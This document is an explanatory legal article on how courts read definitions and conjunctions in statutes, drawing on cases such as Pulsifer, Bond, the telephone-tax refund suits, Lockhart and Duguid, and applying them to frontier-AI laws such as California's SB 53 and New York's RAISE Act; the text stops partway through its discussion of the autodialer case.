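# How courts read technical definitions in AI statutes, and how to draft them

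## What does a definition do in a statute, and how does a court read one?

A statutory definition sets what a word means within one law. Legislatures usually put their definitions in a single section, and the duties, exemptions and penalties elsewhere in the act use the defined words. Definitions matter especially in laws on artificial intelligence (AI), because many of these laws bind only a small class of companies, and the definition determines which companies are in it. "Frontier model", a common name for the most capable AI models, has no settled meaning in everyday speech. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a law aimed at such models without defining them would leave its scope unacceptably uncertain. Some firms would comply unnecessarily, and others would break the law unknowingly.

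### How a definition decides whom a law binds

California's SB 53 (Senate Bill 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, shows how a chain of definitions determines who has a legal duty. Its heaviest duty, which falls on a "large frontier developer", is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is "a foundation model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" that is "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". (10^26 is 1 followed by 26 zeros. A floating-point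 operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part, and which steps to count is open to dispute.) A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

Three invented companies show how the definitions apply. The first trained a foundation model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenues of $600 million last year, so it has every duty in the act. The second trained an identical model but had revenues of $400 million, so it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it need not write a framework. The third has revenues of $50 billion a year and trained its best model with 9 × 10^25 operations. It has no duties as a frontier developer, however capable the model is. A judge does not have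 to decide whether any of the three is at the frontier of the field.

### "Means" and "includes"

The verb in a definition signals whether the list after it is complete. Legislative counsel, the lawyers who draft bills for a legislature, treat "means" as closed and "includes" as open. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) explains that if X "means" A, B and C, then X can never be D, but if X "includes" A, B and C, then X must cover those three and may also cover D or E. Courts start from the same presumption. An appendix to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) lists among the standard rules that items after "include" are only examples. So "includes, but is not limited to" adds nothing, and the House drafters warn that it can do harm, since a reader who finds the phrase in one place may infer a limit wherever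 it is missing.

According to the ABA Journal column *Can a town be a museum?*, a drafter who wants a rule to cover both dogs and cats should write "Dog includes all cats", because "Dog means cat" would leave out the dogs. The column adds that it would be better still to write "dogs and cats".

SB 53 contains both forms. It defines all twelve of its terms with "means", but the second paragraph of the frontier-model definition provides that the quantity of computing power "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. The named kinds of computing therefore count. Courts usually presume that such a list is open, so neither a developer nor a regulator can be sure whether an unnamed kind also counts.

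### When the definition and everyday speech disagree

In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court considered whether Paul Somers was a "whistleblower". Somers, a company vice president, was fired after he reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers. Most people would call that whistleblowing, but the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law under which he sued, defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Somers had not done so before he lost his job, and all nine justices agreed that the Act did not protect him. The majority held that a court must follow an explicit definition even where it departs from the word's ordinary meaning. Somers had objected that this reading removed protection from people who report only internally, whom another part of the Act seemed to cover. The Court answered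 that this part still protected employees who report both internally and to the Commission.

Applied to AI, the ruling suggests that a numerical threshold decides both which models a statute covers and which it excludes. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of more than 200 such models by 2030. The two-hundredth model would not be at the frontier in the ordinary sense, but it would legally be a "frontier model". Conversely, developers can build a small model that has much of a large one's ability, for example by distillation (training the small model on the large one's outputs). Such a model may be highly capable and still fall below the threshold.

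Courts can decline to apply a statutory definition literally, but this exception is narrow. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, spread two toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she was sentenced to six years in prison. The statute's definition of "toxic chemical" seemed to fit, because it covered any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals, and the ban exempted only peaceful purposes. But in *Bond v. United States*, Chief Justice Roberts (2014) held for the majority that the statute did not reach her conduct. He wrote that, read literally, it would make a federal criminal of a parent who considers poisoning the family goldfish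 with vinegar.

Roberts relied on three reasons together. In a case like Bond's, the definition went beyond any normal notion of a chemical weapon. The treaty behind the statute was about war and terrorism. And the literal reading would have shifted responsibility for ordinary local assaults from the states to the federal government, which the Court will not presume Congress intended without a clear indication. He called the case "unusual" and the analysis "appropriately limited".

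Justice Scalia agreed that the conviction could not stand but rejected the majority's reasoning. Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States* reproduces his objection that no earlier opinion had let ordinary meaning prevail over the unambiguous words of a definition. Bryan Garner, the legal lexicographer who wrote a book on interpretation with Scalia, leans toward giving ordinary meaning a role. In *Bryan Garner on Words*, he writes that a defined term can take its meaning entirely from the defining words or keep some of its ordinary meaning. He prefers the second view because drafters are not always good at defining.

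A developer would struggle to use *Bond* against an AI statute. The ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" was clear enough for the Court to use it to narrow the statutory definition, but the ordinary meaning of "frontier model" is much vaguer. The concern about federal power does not arise when a state enforces its own law, and the state AI acts impose civil fines, whereas the defendant in *Bond* faced prison.

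### The tools courts use

Most disputes are less dramatic. The parties accept that the definition governs and disagree about what its words cover. The Congressional Research Service sorts the evidence that judges consult into five kinds:

- Ordinary meaning: judges ask how people commonly understood the word, often with a dictionary, unless it is a term of art, a word with a settled specialist meaning.
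- Context: they read the provision beside its neighbours and the rest of the act.
- Canons of construction: they apply rules of thumb about how legislatures write and what legislatures probably want.
- Legislative history: they look at committee reports, earlier drafts and debates.
- Implementation: they consider how agencies have applied the law, and what would happen in practice under each reading.

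Courts often use the same few canons to resolve disputes over technical definitions. In a list, "and" normally joins items cumulatively and "or" offers alternatives, although *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) shows that the effect of "and" can depend heavily on the rest of the sentence. Under the surplusage canon, courts presume that every part of a statute has some effect. Under the last-antecedent rule, a trailing phrase modifies only the item just before it, while the series-qualifier canon applies the phrase to every item in a parallel list. Courts also presume that a word keeps one meaning throughout an act and that a change of wording signals a change of meaning. Under the rule of lenity, they resolve real ambiguity in a penal law in the defendant's favour. They may also correct an obvious clerical mistake, known as a scrivener's error.

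None of these canons binds a court. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes them as presumptions that text and context can rebut, and notes that they can conflict, as the last-antecedent rule and the series-qualifier canon do. Courts apply lenity only after the other tools have failed to settle the question, and judges disagree about when that point arrives.

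### Federal, state and European habits

Courts differ in which tools they give the most weight. Federal judges in the United States begin with the text. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* cites *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court wrote that it normally looks for the ordinary public meaning of a law's terms at the time of enactment. Federal judges disagree about what else they may consider. In *Digital Realty*, Justices Sotomayor and Breyer wrote separately to defend the use of a Senate committee report, while Justices Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch wrote that what Congress enacted governs, regardless of what it intended.

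State courts are the final interpreters of the state AI laws, and those in California and New York describe their task differently. California's Code of Civil Procedure requires judges to pursue the legislature's intention where possible. California courts still start with the text, and in *Curle v. Superior Court* (2001) the state's Supreme Court called an express definition ordinarily binding. But when the text allows more than one reasonable reading, judges there turn readily to committee analyses, earlier versions of the bill and the act's purpose. New York's highest court likewise treats legislative intent as the goal and the text as the clearest sign of it, as in *Majewski v. Broadalbin-Perth Central School District* (1998). New York lawyers routinely cite the "bill jacket", the file of letters and memoranda that the governor's office collects while a bill awaits signature.

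The difference could matter for SB 53. Suppose that some years from now a small company uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model that is far behind the state of the art. Its lawyers could point to the act's findings, where the Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A federal textualist would probably give that little weight against a plain number. A California judge might take the argument more seriously, but the state could respond that the same act requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the definitions need updating. That suggests lawmakers expected them to become outdated and meant to correct them themselves, so the company would most likely lose in either court.

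The Court of Justice of the European Union (EU), which has the final say on EU legislation, gives purpose a larger role. EU laws exist in 24 equally authentic language versions, so no single version can settle a dispute. In *CILFIT* (1982) the Court held that interpreting EU law involves comparing the language versions, and that each provision must be read in its context and in light of the objectives of EU law as a whole. In *Bouchereau* (1977) it held that when the versions diverge, a provision must be interpreted by the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to. An argument about the EU's AI Act that depends on the placing of one English comma is therefore weak.

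### The AI laws and where they stand

Courts have had almost no time to interpret frontier-model definitions, since the oldest of the state acts took effect in January 2026. Predictions about how courts will read these definitions rest on analogy with rulings about other statutes, many of them federal.

| Measure | Main size test | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
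| EU AI Act (2024) | Presumption above 10^25 operations | In force since August 2024; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training cost | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; enforcement starts January 2027 |
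| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act (US House draft) | More than 10^26 operations | Draft; not law |

The American figure of 10^26 operations began as a temporary test in President Biden's order, which required companies to report on certain powerful models. It was to apply until the Department of Commerce could write its own test. Models trained mainly on biological sequence data had a lower threshold of 10^23. According to Maldonado, no model on the market had crossed the main threshold at the time.

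California's first attempt, SB 1047, adopted the same number but changed the rest of the definition. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models trained with less computing if they could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model above the threshold. The final version dropped that alternative and required models to meet the cost condition as well as the computing threshold. After the veto, SB 53 defined the models by the operations count alone and replaced the cost condition with the $500 million revenue test for the company.

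New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a $100 million compute-cost floor and covered distilled models. The 2026 amendment removed both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's summary, reports that the amended act shares California's operations threshold and revenue test. The bill text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's frontier-model definition almost word for word. The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is California's maximum for each violation. Illinois then adopted matching language, and the House draft uses it too, so a ruling on that language in one state will interest lawyers in the others, although it will not bind their courts. No federal frontier-AI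 bill had become law by early December 2026.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission may place a model in the systemic-risk category even if it falls below the threshold. In the American statutes, a model must exceed the operations threshold to be a frontier model, and a developer whose model exceeds it has no comparable chance to argue that the model is harmless.

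## When does "and" mean each item, and when all of them together?

Most definitions contain a list, and whether a law applies can depend on how many of the items a person or model must meet. The answer is usually clear in an affirmative sentence. For example, a foundation model must meet three tests joined by "and", so a model that fails one is not a foundation model. Lawyers call such a list conjunctive, and they call a list disjunctive if any one item is enough. A negative word before the list makes the answer much harder to determine. "Don't drink and drive" forbids only the combination, but a hospital's instruction not to eat and drink before surgery has the same grammar and forbids each on its own.

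### A list after "does not have"

The leading American decision on this problem is the Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty to distributing at least 50 grams of methamphetamine and faced a minimum sentence of 15 years. A federal provision that lawyers call the "safety valve" lets a judge go below such a minimum if the defendant meets five conditions. Congress relaxed one of them in the First Step Act of 2018, and the judge must now find that "the defendant does not have":

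- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out any that come from 1-point offenses;
- (B) a prior 3-point offense; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offense.

The points come from the federal Sentencing Guidelines and depend on the length of the sentence for each past conviction. A prison term of more than 13 months adds three points, a term between 60 days and 13 months adds two, and anything shorter adds one. Pulsifer had two 3-point offenses, so he had item B and, with six points in total, item A. He did not have item C, a 2-point violent offense.

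On Pulsifer's reading, only the combination of A, B and C disqualifies a defendant, so he was eligible because he lacked one of them. On the government's reading, the provision is a checklist, and any one of the three disqualifies him. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, explained the difference with school arithmetic. Pulsifer in effect put parentheses around the list, so that a court asks whether the defendant lacks "(A, B, and C)", as a pupil working out 5 − (2 + 1) adds the 2 and the 1 before subtracting. The government read the sentence without parentheses and applied "does not have" to each item in turn.

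Both sides agreed that "and" means "along with". They disagreed about whether the opening words apply separately to each item. In an affirmative sentence this rarely matters, because someone who bought a novel and a memoir also bought a novel and bought a memoir. After a negative, the readings give different results, and a person with one or two of the three items is eligible under one reading and ineligible under the other. The federal courts of appeals had split four to three on which reading was right.

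Kagan held that grammar permits both readings and that only the content of the items can decide between them. She answered each of Pulsifer's examples with one that went the other way. Someone who is "not free on Saturday and Sunday" is probably busy on both days. She also cited a federal definition under which "offenses against the United States" does not include military offenses, offenses against the laws of the District of Columbia, and offenses triable in tribal courts. A crime of any one of these kinds is excluded; it does not have to be all three. This example matters for AI statutes because their definitions often end with a list of exclusions.

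She then pointed out that a defendant with a 3-point offense and a 2-point offense has at least five points, more than the four that A allows. Anyone who has B and C therefore has A, so on Pulsifer's reading Congress could have deleted A without changing the outcome for any defendant. On the government's reading, A has its own effect because it excludes, for example, a person with three non-violent 2-point offenses and nothing more serious. The surplusage canon applies with special force when a reading would leave a whole subparagraph with no effect.

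The Supreme Court also objected that Pulsifer's reading would not match eligibility to the seriousness of a defendant's record. A defendant with one 3-point offense and one 2-point violent offense, five points in all, would be ineligible, while one with five violent 3-point offenses, 15 points in all, would remain eligible because he had no 2-point violent offense.

Pulsifer asked why Congress had not written "or" if it wanted a checklist. Kagan answered that "or" would have produced the same dispute. The government would have read "does not have A, B, or C" as requiring the absence of all three, and Pulsifer would have read it as satisfied by the absence of any one. She gave two examples to show that both readings are possible. A chef who buys broccoli if the supplier "does not have spinach, eggplant, or cauliflower" probably buys it only when all three are missing. A chef who places an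 order if the restaurant "does not have meat, produce, or bread" probably orders as soon as one runs out.

### The dissent

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the text was clearer than that. "If not" often works like "unless", so an ordinary reader would take the provision to mean that a defendant is eligible unless he has A, B and C together. The rest of the safety valve supported this reading. In three of the other four conditions, Congress used "or" when it wanted any one of several bad facts to disqualify a defendant. One condition excludes anyone who acted as an "organizer, leader, manager, or supervisor" in the crime. Congress also repeated words that it wanted to apply to several items, such as "as determined under the sentencing guidelines", which appears separately in A, B and C.

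Gorsuch also stressed that the government had changed its position. In the lower courts it had conceded that Pulsifer's reading was the most natural one, and had at first argued that "and" in this provision meant "or". After the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that argument in 2021, the government accepted that "and" means "and" and argued instead that the opening words carry over to each item. In Gorsuch's view, this required judges to delete "does not have" from the top of the list and insert it three times below. He accused the majority of reviving the abandoned argument when it played down the difference between "and" and "or" within the safety valve. Kagan answered that drafters track important terms more carefully than conjunctions, and that Congress wrote the "or" in the organizer condition in 1994, 24 years before it wrote the "and".

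The two sides disagreed about redundancy because they read a technical term in the Guidelines differently. Very old convictions add nothing to a defendant's score. Gorsuch reasoned that a conviction with a long sentence is still a "3-point offense" even when it is too old to count. A defendant could then meet B and C with fewer than five points, and he would stay eligible because he did not meet A. Kagan replied that the Guidelines give an offense points only by adding them to the total, so an offense that adds nothing is a zero-point offense. Most of the case depends on this dispute, because if Gorsuch is right, A is not redundant and the majority is left with only its argument about sorting.

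Gorsuch replied that Congress often legislates by formula, and that formulas produce odd results in borderline cases. The government's own reading produced one, because a single extra day in prison turns a 2-point offense into a 3-point offense and ends eligibility. He cited a Sentencing Commission estimate, based on 2021 data, that about 33% of drug offenders were eligible under the old rule, and that about 44% would be eligible on the government's reading and 66% on Pulsifer's. He would have applied the rule of lenity if doubt remained, but the majority found no real ambiguity for it to resolve.

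### How ordinary readers understood the sentence

Gorsuch also relied on a survey, which Mother Jones described as a first for the Supreme Court on a question of a statute's ordinary meaning. In an earlier case, Chief Justice Roberts had asked whether the best way to settle such questions might be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. The linguist Jesse Egbert and the law professors Thomas Lee and Kevin Tobia ran a similar poll and submitted it in a friend-of-the-court brief. They described the method in an essay published before the ruling.

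Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023), in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, recruited 500 US residents online and kept the 367 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each participant saw 15 cards, one for every combination of a cat, a dog, an elephant and a turtle (or, for some participants, a knife, a fork, a plate and shoes). They then selected every card that fitted a sentence, which was randomly assigned from four versions. For "This card does not have a cat, dog, and elephant", only the card with the turtle alone fits the checklist reading, while 13 cards fit the combination reading.

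| Wording of the sentence | All three must be absent | Only the combination must be absent | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "does not have A, B, and C" | 38% | 50% | 12% |
| "does not have A, B, or C" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| neither A, nor B, nor C | 98% | about 2% for these two columns together | |
| not all three of A, B, and C | about 24% for this column and "other" together | 76% | |

Gorsuch was right that the largest group took Pulsifer's side, but that group was only half of the sample, and the gap between 50% and 38% was not statistically significant. When the researchers then asked people to rate both readings of the "and" sentence, 44% found both reasonable. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, Justice Barrett raised the 38% figure with Pulsifer's lawyer, who was relying on the 50%.

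The survey left out the context that Kagan thought decisive. The researchers chose animals and cutlery so that people's views about crime would not affect their answers, and they acknowledged that context might favor either reading of a real sentence. Jonas, in the law-firm column *Data in Practice*, reports a similar objection from the hosts of a legal podcast, who said that nobody knows what speaker or audience the respondents imagined. So the result fits the majority's premise that the sentence is ambiguous on its own, but it is little help in judging the next step, in which the majority read the items and found only one plausible meaning.

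The survey results on "or" are far more damaging to the majority. Kagan had suggested that "does not have A, B, or C" would have been just as open to dispute. All of the roughly 60 people who saw that sentence read it the same way, and only 7% found both readings reasonable. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern in a database of more than a billion words of American news. Writers used "not drink or smoke" 107 times and "not drink and smoke" twice. For drinking and driving, where the combination is the danger, they wrote "and" 299 times and "or" once. Kagan's chef example shows that the other reading of "or" is possible, but it seems to be rare and to need a context that strongly suggests it.

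The same researchers found 125 lists in the United States Code built like the one in *Pulsifer*. The wording alone settled which reading was right in only two of them, and those two had opposite readings. Congress evidently writes such lists often and leaves readers to work out the meaning from the subject matter.

### The telephone tax

*Pulsifer* was a dispute about what "and" connects. The dispute over the federal telephone tax was a cruder one, over whether "and" could mean "or" in an affirmative definition. In 1965 Congress redefined the taxable long-distance call as one with a charge that "varies in amount with the distance and elapsed transmission time". AT&T, then the country's only long-distance company, billed that way. As competitors entered the market, companies moved to flat rates per minute, and in 1997 AT&T also stopped charging by distance. Phone companies kept collecting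 the 3% tax.

Large customers sued for refunds, including the insurer American Bankers, which sought $361,763. The trial judge in its case held that "and" in the definition was ambiguous and meant "or", so a charge that varied only with time was taxable. The Journal of Accountancy contrasted that decision with one from an Ohio court, which read the same word the opposite way in a suit by the retailer OfficeMax.

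The government lost both cases on appeal. In *American Bankers Insurance Group v. United States* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit reversed the trial judge. It presumed that "and" is conjunctive unless the context shows otherwise, and found nothing in the context that did. It observed that Congress in 1965 had expected the tax to end within four years, so it had reason to describe existing service narrowly instead of choosing words that could adapt. The court said that if the definition no longer fitted the industry, the tax authorities should ask Congress to change it.

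In a 1979 ruling on calls between ships and the shore, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) admitted that a charge that did not vary with distance fell outside the literal definition, but it taxed the calls anyway, reasoning that Congress would have wanted it to. The Eleventh Circuit gave that ruling no weight because it considered the text clear.

In *OfficeMax, Inc. v. United States* (2005), the Sixth Circuit took the government's argument more seriously. Judge Sutton acknowledged that the same tax provisions use "and" in more than one way. They define "communications services" as local service, toll service and teletypewriter exchange service, and each is taxable by itself, since no service could be all three. Lists of kinds often work this way, and a definition of AI systems that lists several types of software would too. But "distance and elapsed transmission time" lists requirements that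 a single charge must meet.

Sutton collected the cases in which courts had read "and" as "or" and found that they did so only to avoid an incoherent result. In one, a law covered employers engaged in the "ginning and compressing of cotton", and a conjunctive reading would have covered nobody because no business ever did both. A conjunctive reading of the telephone definition made sense, because in 1965 it described every ordinary long-distance call in the country. The government's reading was odd because it implied that Congress had meant to tax calls priced by distance alone, so that a call from Ohio to Montana would cost the same whether it lasted a minute or two months. The government could not point to any company that had ever billed that way.

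Judge Rogers dissented and would have ruled for the government. The government had a serious argument. Congress was plainly trying to tax long-distance calls, calls were still long-distance after the billing changed, and it is hard to believe that anyone in 1965 meant to let companies end the tax by changing how they priced calls. The majority answered that Congress had chosen to define the service by how companies charged for it, and a court could not substitute a definition it liked better.

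In *Notice 2005-79* (2005), the IRS told taxpayers that it would keep litigating and was pursuing appeals in five circuits, but the losses continued. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the railway company Amtrak, reasoning that judges may not supply what a legislature left out. The industry newsletter projectfinance.law reported in *Telephone companies* that the IRS had lost ten times in a row, with 19 cases still to come, and that taxpayers had already won $12 million in refund claims. The Second Circuit, whose opinion Justia reproduces, then joined the other three.

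In May 2006 the IRS conceded, stopped applying the tax to long-distance service, and offered refunds to everyone who had paid it since the end of February 2003, including households that had never sued. Estimates at the time put the cost at around $13 billion, more than the $9 billion in potential claims that the government had warned the Sixth Circuit about.

Courts will probably treat an affirmative "and" in an AI statute the same way. If California's SB 1047 had become law and training had then become much cheaper, a developer whose model exceeded the bill's computing threshold but not its cost threshold could have cited the telephone cases with some confidence.

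### When a court did read "and" as "or"

California's highest court went the other way in *People v. Skinner* (1985). Proposition 8, a ballot measure that the state's voters passed in 1982, required a defendant pleading insanity to prove that he was incapable of understanding the nature of his act "and" of distinguishing right from wrong. The traditional English test, which California had followed until 1978, joined the same two elements with "or", so either incapacity was enough.

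Skinner had strangled his wife while on a day pass from a state mental hospital. He knew he was killing her, but he believed the marriage vow gave him a God-given right to do it. The trial judge found that he would be insane under a test with "or" but was sane under a test with "and", and convicted him. The state Supreme Court reversed. It concluded that the voters had wanted to bring back the traditional test, which a 1978 decision had replaced with a broader one. It found nothing in the ballot materials to suggest that they wanted a test stricter than any the state had used in modern times. A literal reading would also have raised constitutional doubts about punishing people who could not know that they were doing wrong. Chief Justice Bird dissented because she thought the voters had adopted plain words that the court had no power to change.

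*Skinner* is hard to square with the telephone cases on the text alone, because "and" was as clear in the insanity test as in the tax. The cases differed in three ways. First, the California court had a specific older rule that the voters were apparently trying to restore, whereas the telephone definition had no predecessor with "or". Second, reading Proposition 8 literally took a defence away from the seriously ill, while reading the tax literally only cost the Treasury money, and courts are reluctant to extend a tax beyond its words. Third, the California court was willing to put the measure's purpose ahead of the literal meaning of "and". The third difference matters most for AI law, because a dispute over SB 53 would reach the court that decided *Skinner*, which need not follow *Pulsifer* or *OfficeMax* when it construes a state statute.

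### "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"

In both the California and New York frontier-model acts, the definition of "catastrophic risk", the danger that developers' safety frameworks must address, contains a list that follows a negative. In California's SB 53, the term means roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is conduct by the model "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. No court has interpreted the phrase, which leaves open whether the lack of one form of human control is enough or all three must be missing.

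Suppose that a criminal group uses a model to empty bank accounts. The answer depends on what the humans did.

| What the humans did | If all three must be absent | If lacking one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Started the model and went away | Within the definition | Within the definition |
| Watched every step, ready to stop it, but never stepped in | Outside | Within |
| Watched, directed and corrected the model throughout | Outside | Outside |

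The evidence on ordinary usage favours the reading in which all three must be absent. Every respondent in the survey by Tobia and colleagues understood "does not have A, B, or C" that way, although the acts use "no" rather than "does not have". Formal logic gives the same reading, since denying "A or B or C" means denying each of them.

Under *Pulsifer*, a court should also look at the items themselves. The Supreme Court accepted that a list with "or" can work like the chef's meat, produce and bread, where running out of one is enough. A state attorney general could argue that human oversight, intervention and supervision work the same way, because they are separate safeguards and losing any of them is dangerous. That would be a good argument if the phrase described when a model is unsafe to run. But its purpose in the definition seems to be to separate crimes that the model carries out by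 itself from crimes in which a person uses the model as a tool. If lacking one item were enough, the phrase would hardly separate anything, because nobody has a reason to intervene in an attack that goes smoothly. Almost every successful crime committed with a model would then qualify, however closely a human controlled it.

The surplusage canon, which was central to *Pulsifer*, does not help here. Supervision is arguably one form of oversight, so anything without oversight also lacks supervision. The word "supervision" is therefore redundant if all three must be absent, and "oversight" is redundant if lacking one is enough. Either way, a court would probably conclude that the drafters used near-synonyms to be safe.

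Drafting history also gives some support to the narrower reading. The vetoed SB 1047 covered certain harms by a model acting with "limited" human oversight, intervention, or supervision. SB 53 changed "limited" to "no meaningful", which suggests that legislators wanted to reach fewer cases. SB 53 also introduces its list of incidents, and its list of exclusions from "catastrophic risk", with the words "any of the following". Its drafters therefore had wording for saying that one item is enough, and did not use it for human control. Kagan would give that contrast little weight, since the lists differ in length and layout. New York's history is harder to interpret. The RAISE Act originally referred only to "no meaningful human intervention", and the three-part phrase arrived with the 2026 amendment that brought the act closer to California's, so legislators may simply have copied it.

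A California court could still follow *Skinner* and give the phrase the wider meaning if the narrow one defeated the purpose of the act. It would have little reason to, because the definition separately covers the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user, which developers' frameworks must also address. The definition also covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whether or not a human is in charge. The better reading is that all three forms of control must be missing. Lawyers would then argue mostly about "meaningful", such as whether control is meaningful when a person has a log of the model's actions open on a screen but does not read it.

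## Which words does a trailing phrase modify?

The definition of "catastrophic risk" in the California and New York acts lists two harms, mass casualties and property damage, followed by the phrase "arising from a single incident". Under the last-antecedent rule, that phrase would limit only property damage, while under the series-qualifier canon it would limit both harms. The Supreme Court has relied on each canon since 2000. California's vetoed SB 1047 was similarly unclear about what its cost condition referred to.

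### Cases that confined the phrase to the last item

Courts usually cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003) for the last-antecedent rule. Pauline Thomas applied for disability benefits after her employer eliminated her job as an elevator operator. The Social Security Act treats people as disabled only if they can do neither their previous work nor any other substantial work "which exists in the national economy". The agency found that Thomas could still operate an elevator. She argued that hardly any such jobs were left, so her previous work no longer existed in the national economy. The Court unanimously accepted the agency's view that the final phrase describes only the "other" work, so it did not matter whether her old job had disappeared.

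Justice Scalia compared the provision to parents' warning that they will punish their teenage son if he throws a party or does anything else that damages the house. If he throws the party, he cannot escape punishment by showing that the house is undamaged.

*Barnhart* is weaker support for the rule than courts sometimes assume. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Ruling, SSR 05–1c* (2005) records that the Court affirmed the agency's reading as reasonable, an easier test to meet than whether it was the best reading. The statutory sentence also contained no list of parallel items.

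*Lockhart v. United States* (2016) did involve such a list. Avondale Lockhart was convicted of possessing child pornography, which carries a ten-year minimum sentence for anyone with an earlier state conviction for one of three kinds of offense. The statute lists aggravated sexual abuse first, then sexual abuse, and finally "abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction was for sexually abusing his adult girlfriend, so the minimum applied only if "involving a minor or ward" modified only the last item.

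The Court held by six votes to two that they did, in an opinion by Justice Sotomayor (2016). BriefCatch's *Textualism Whiplash* reproduces her example of a request for a defensive catcher, a quick-footed shortstop, or a pitcher from last year's champions, the Kansas City Royals. Only the pitcher has to come from the Royals. She also noted that a chapter of federal law lists aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, and sexual abuse of a minor or ward, in that order, and inferred that Congress had used the chapter as a template.

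Justice Kagan, dissenting in *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), answered with the example of a friend who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie". The friend wants any actor she meets to be from that movie, so the trailing phrase modifies "actor" as well as "producer". Kagan allowed an exception for items so different that the phrase cannot sensibly modify all of them. In "a President, Supreme Court Justice, or actor involved with Star Wars", the phrase modifies only "actor". She also relied on a Senate report that described the state offenses as "any State child abuse law". The majority dismissed that description as incomplete.

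Both examples are convincing, apparently because of a difference that neither canon mentions. In the baseball sentence, each player already has his own description, so the phrase about the Royals seems to describe only the pitcher. In the film sentence, the actor and the director have no description except the one at the end. Lockhart's list falls somewhere between the two, which may be why the justices disagreed.

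### The autodialer definition

Five years later Sotomayor wrote for the Court again, and this time she extended a trailing phrase to the whole list. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) is the closest of the three cases to the AI statutes, because it concerned the definition of a technology. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls to cell phones, hospital rooms and emergency lines from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer. Congress defined an autodialer as equipment with the capacity:

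- (A) "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called", then a comma, then "using a random or sequential number generator"; and
- (B) "to dial such numbers".

In 2014 Noah Duguid received several text messages from Facebook warning him that someone had tried to log in to his account, though he had never had one. His phone number may once have belonged to a Facebook user. Facebook's system sent texts to numbers in a database and did not generate any at random. If the phrase about a number generator modifies only "produce", any equipment that can store numbers and dial them is an autodialer, including Facebook's. If it also modifies "store", the law does not cover Facebook's system.

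The federal appeals courts had split three to three. The Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits held that equipment that dials stored numbers could be an autodialer without a number generator, and the Third, Seventh and Eleventh held that it could not. Recipients could recover $500 for each unlawful call or text, or up to $1,500 if the caller acted knowingly, so a company that texted its customers from a database faced a much greater risk of liability in New York, which is in the Second Circuit, than in Chicago, which is in the Seventh.

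All nine justices ruled for Facebook. Sotomayor began with the series-qualifier canon, then turned to the sentence's structure. "Store" and "produce" share one object, "telephone numbers to be called", so the clause is a unit, and it would be odd for the final phrase to modify only half of it. The comma before the phrase supported the same reading, because under the leading treatises such a comma is evidence that the phrase modifies every item. The last-antecedent rule would not have helped Duguid, because he needed the phrase to skip the nearest words, "telephone numbers to be called", and modify "produce" but not "store".

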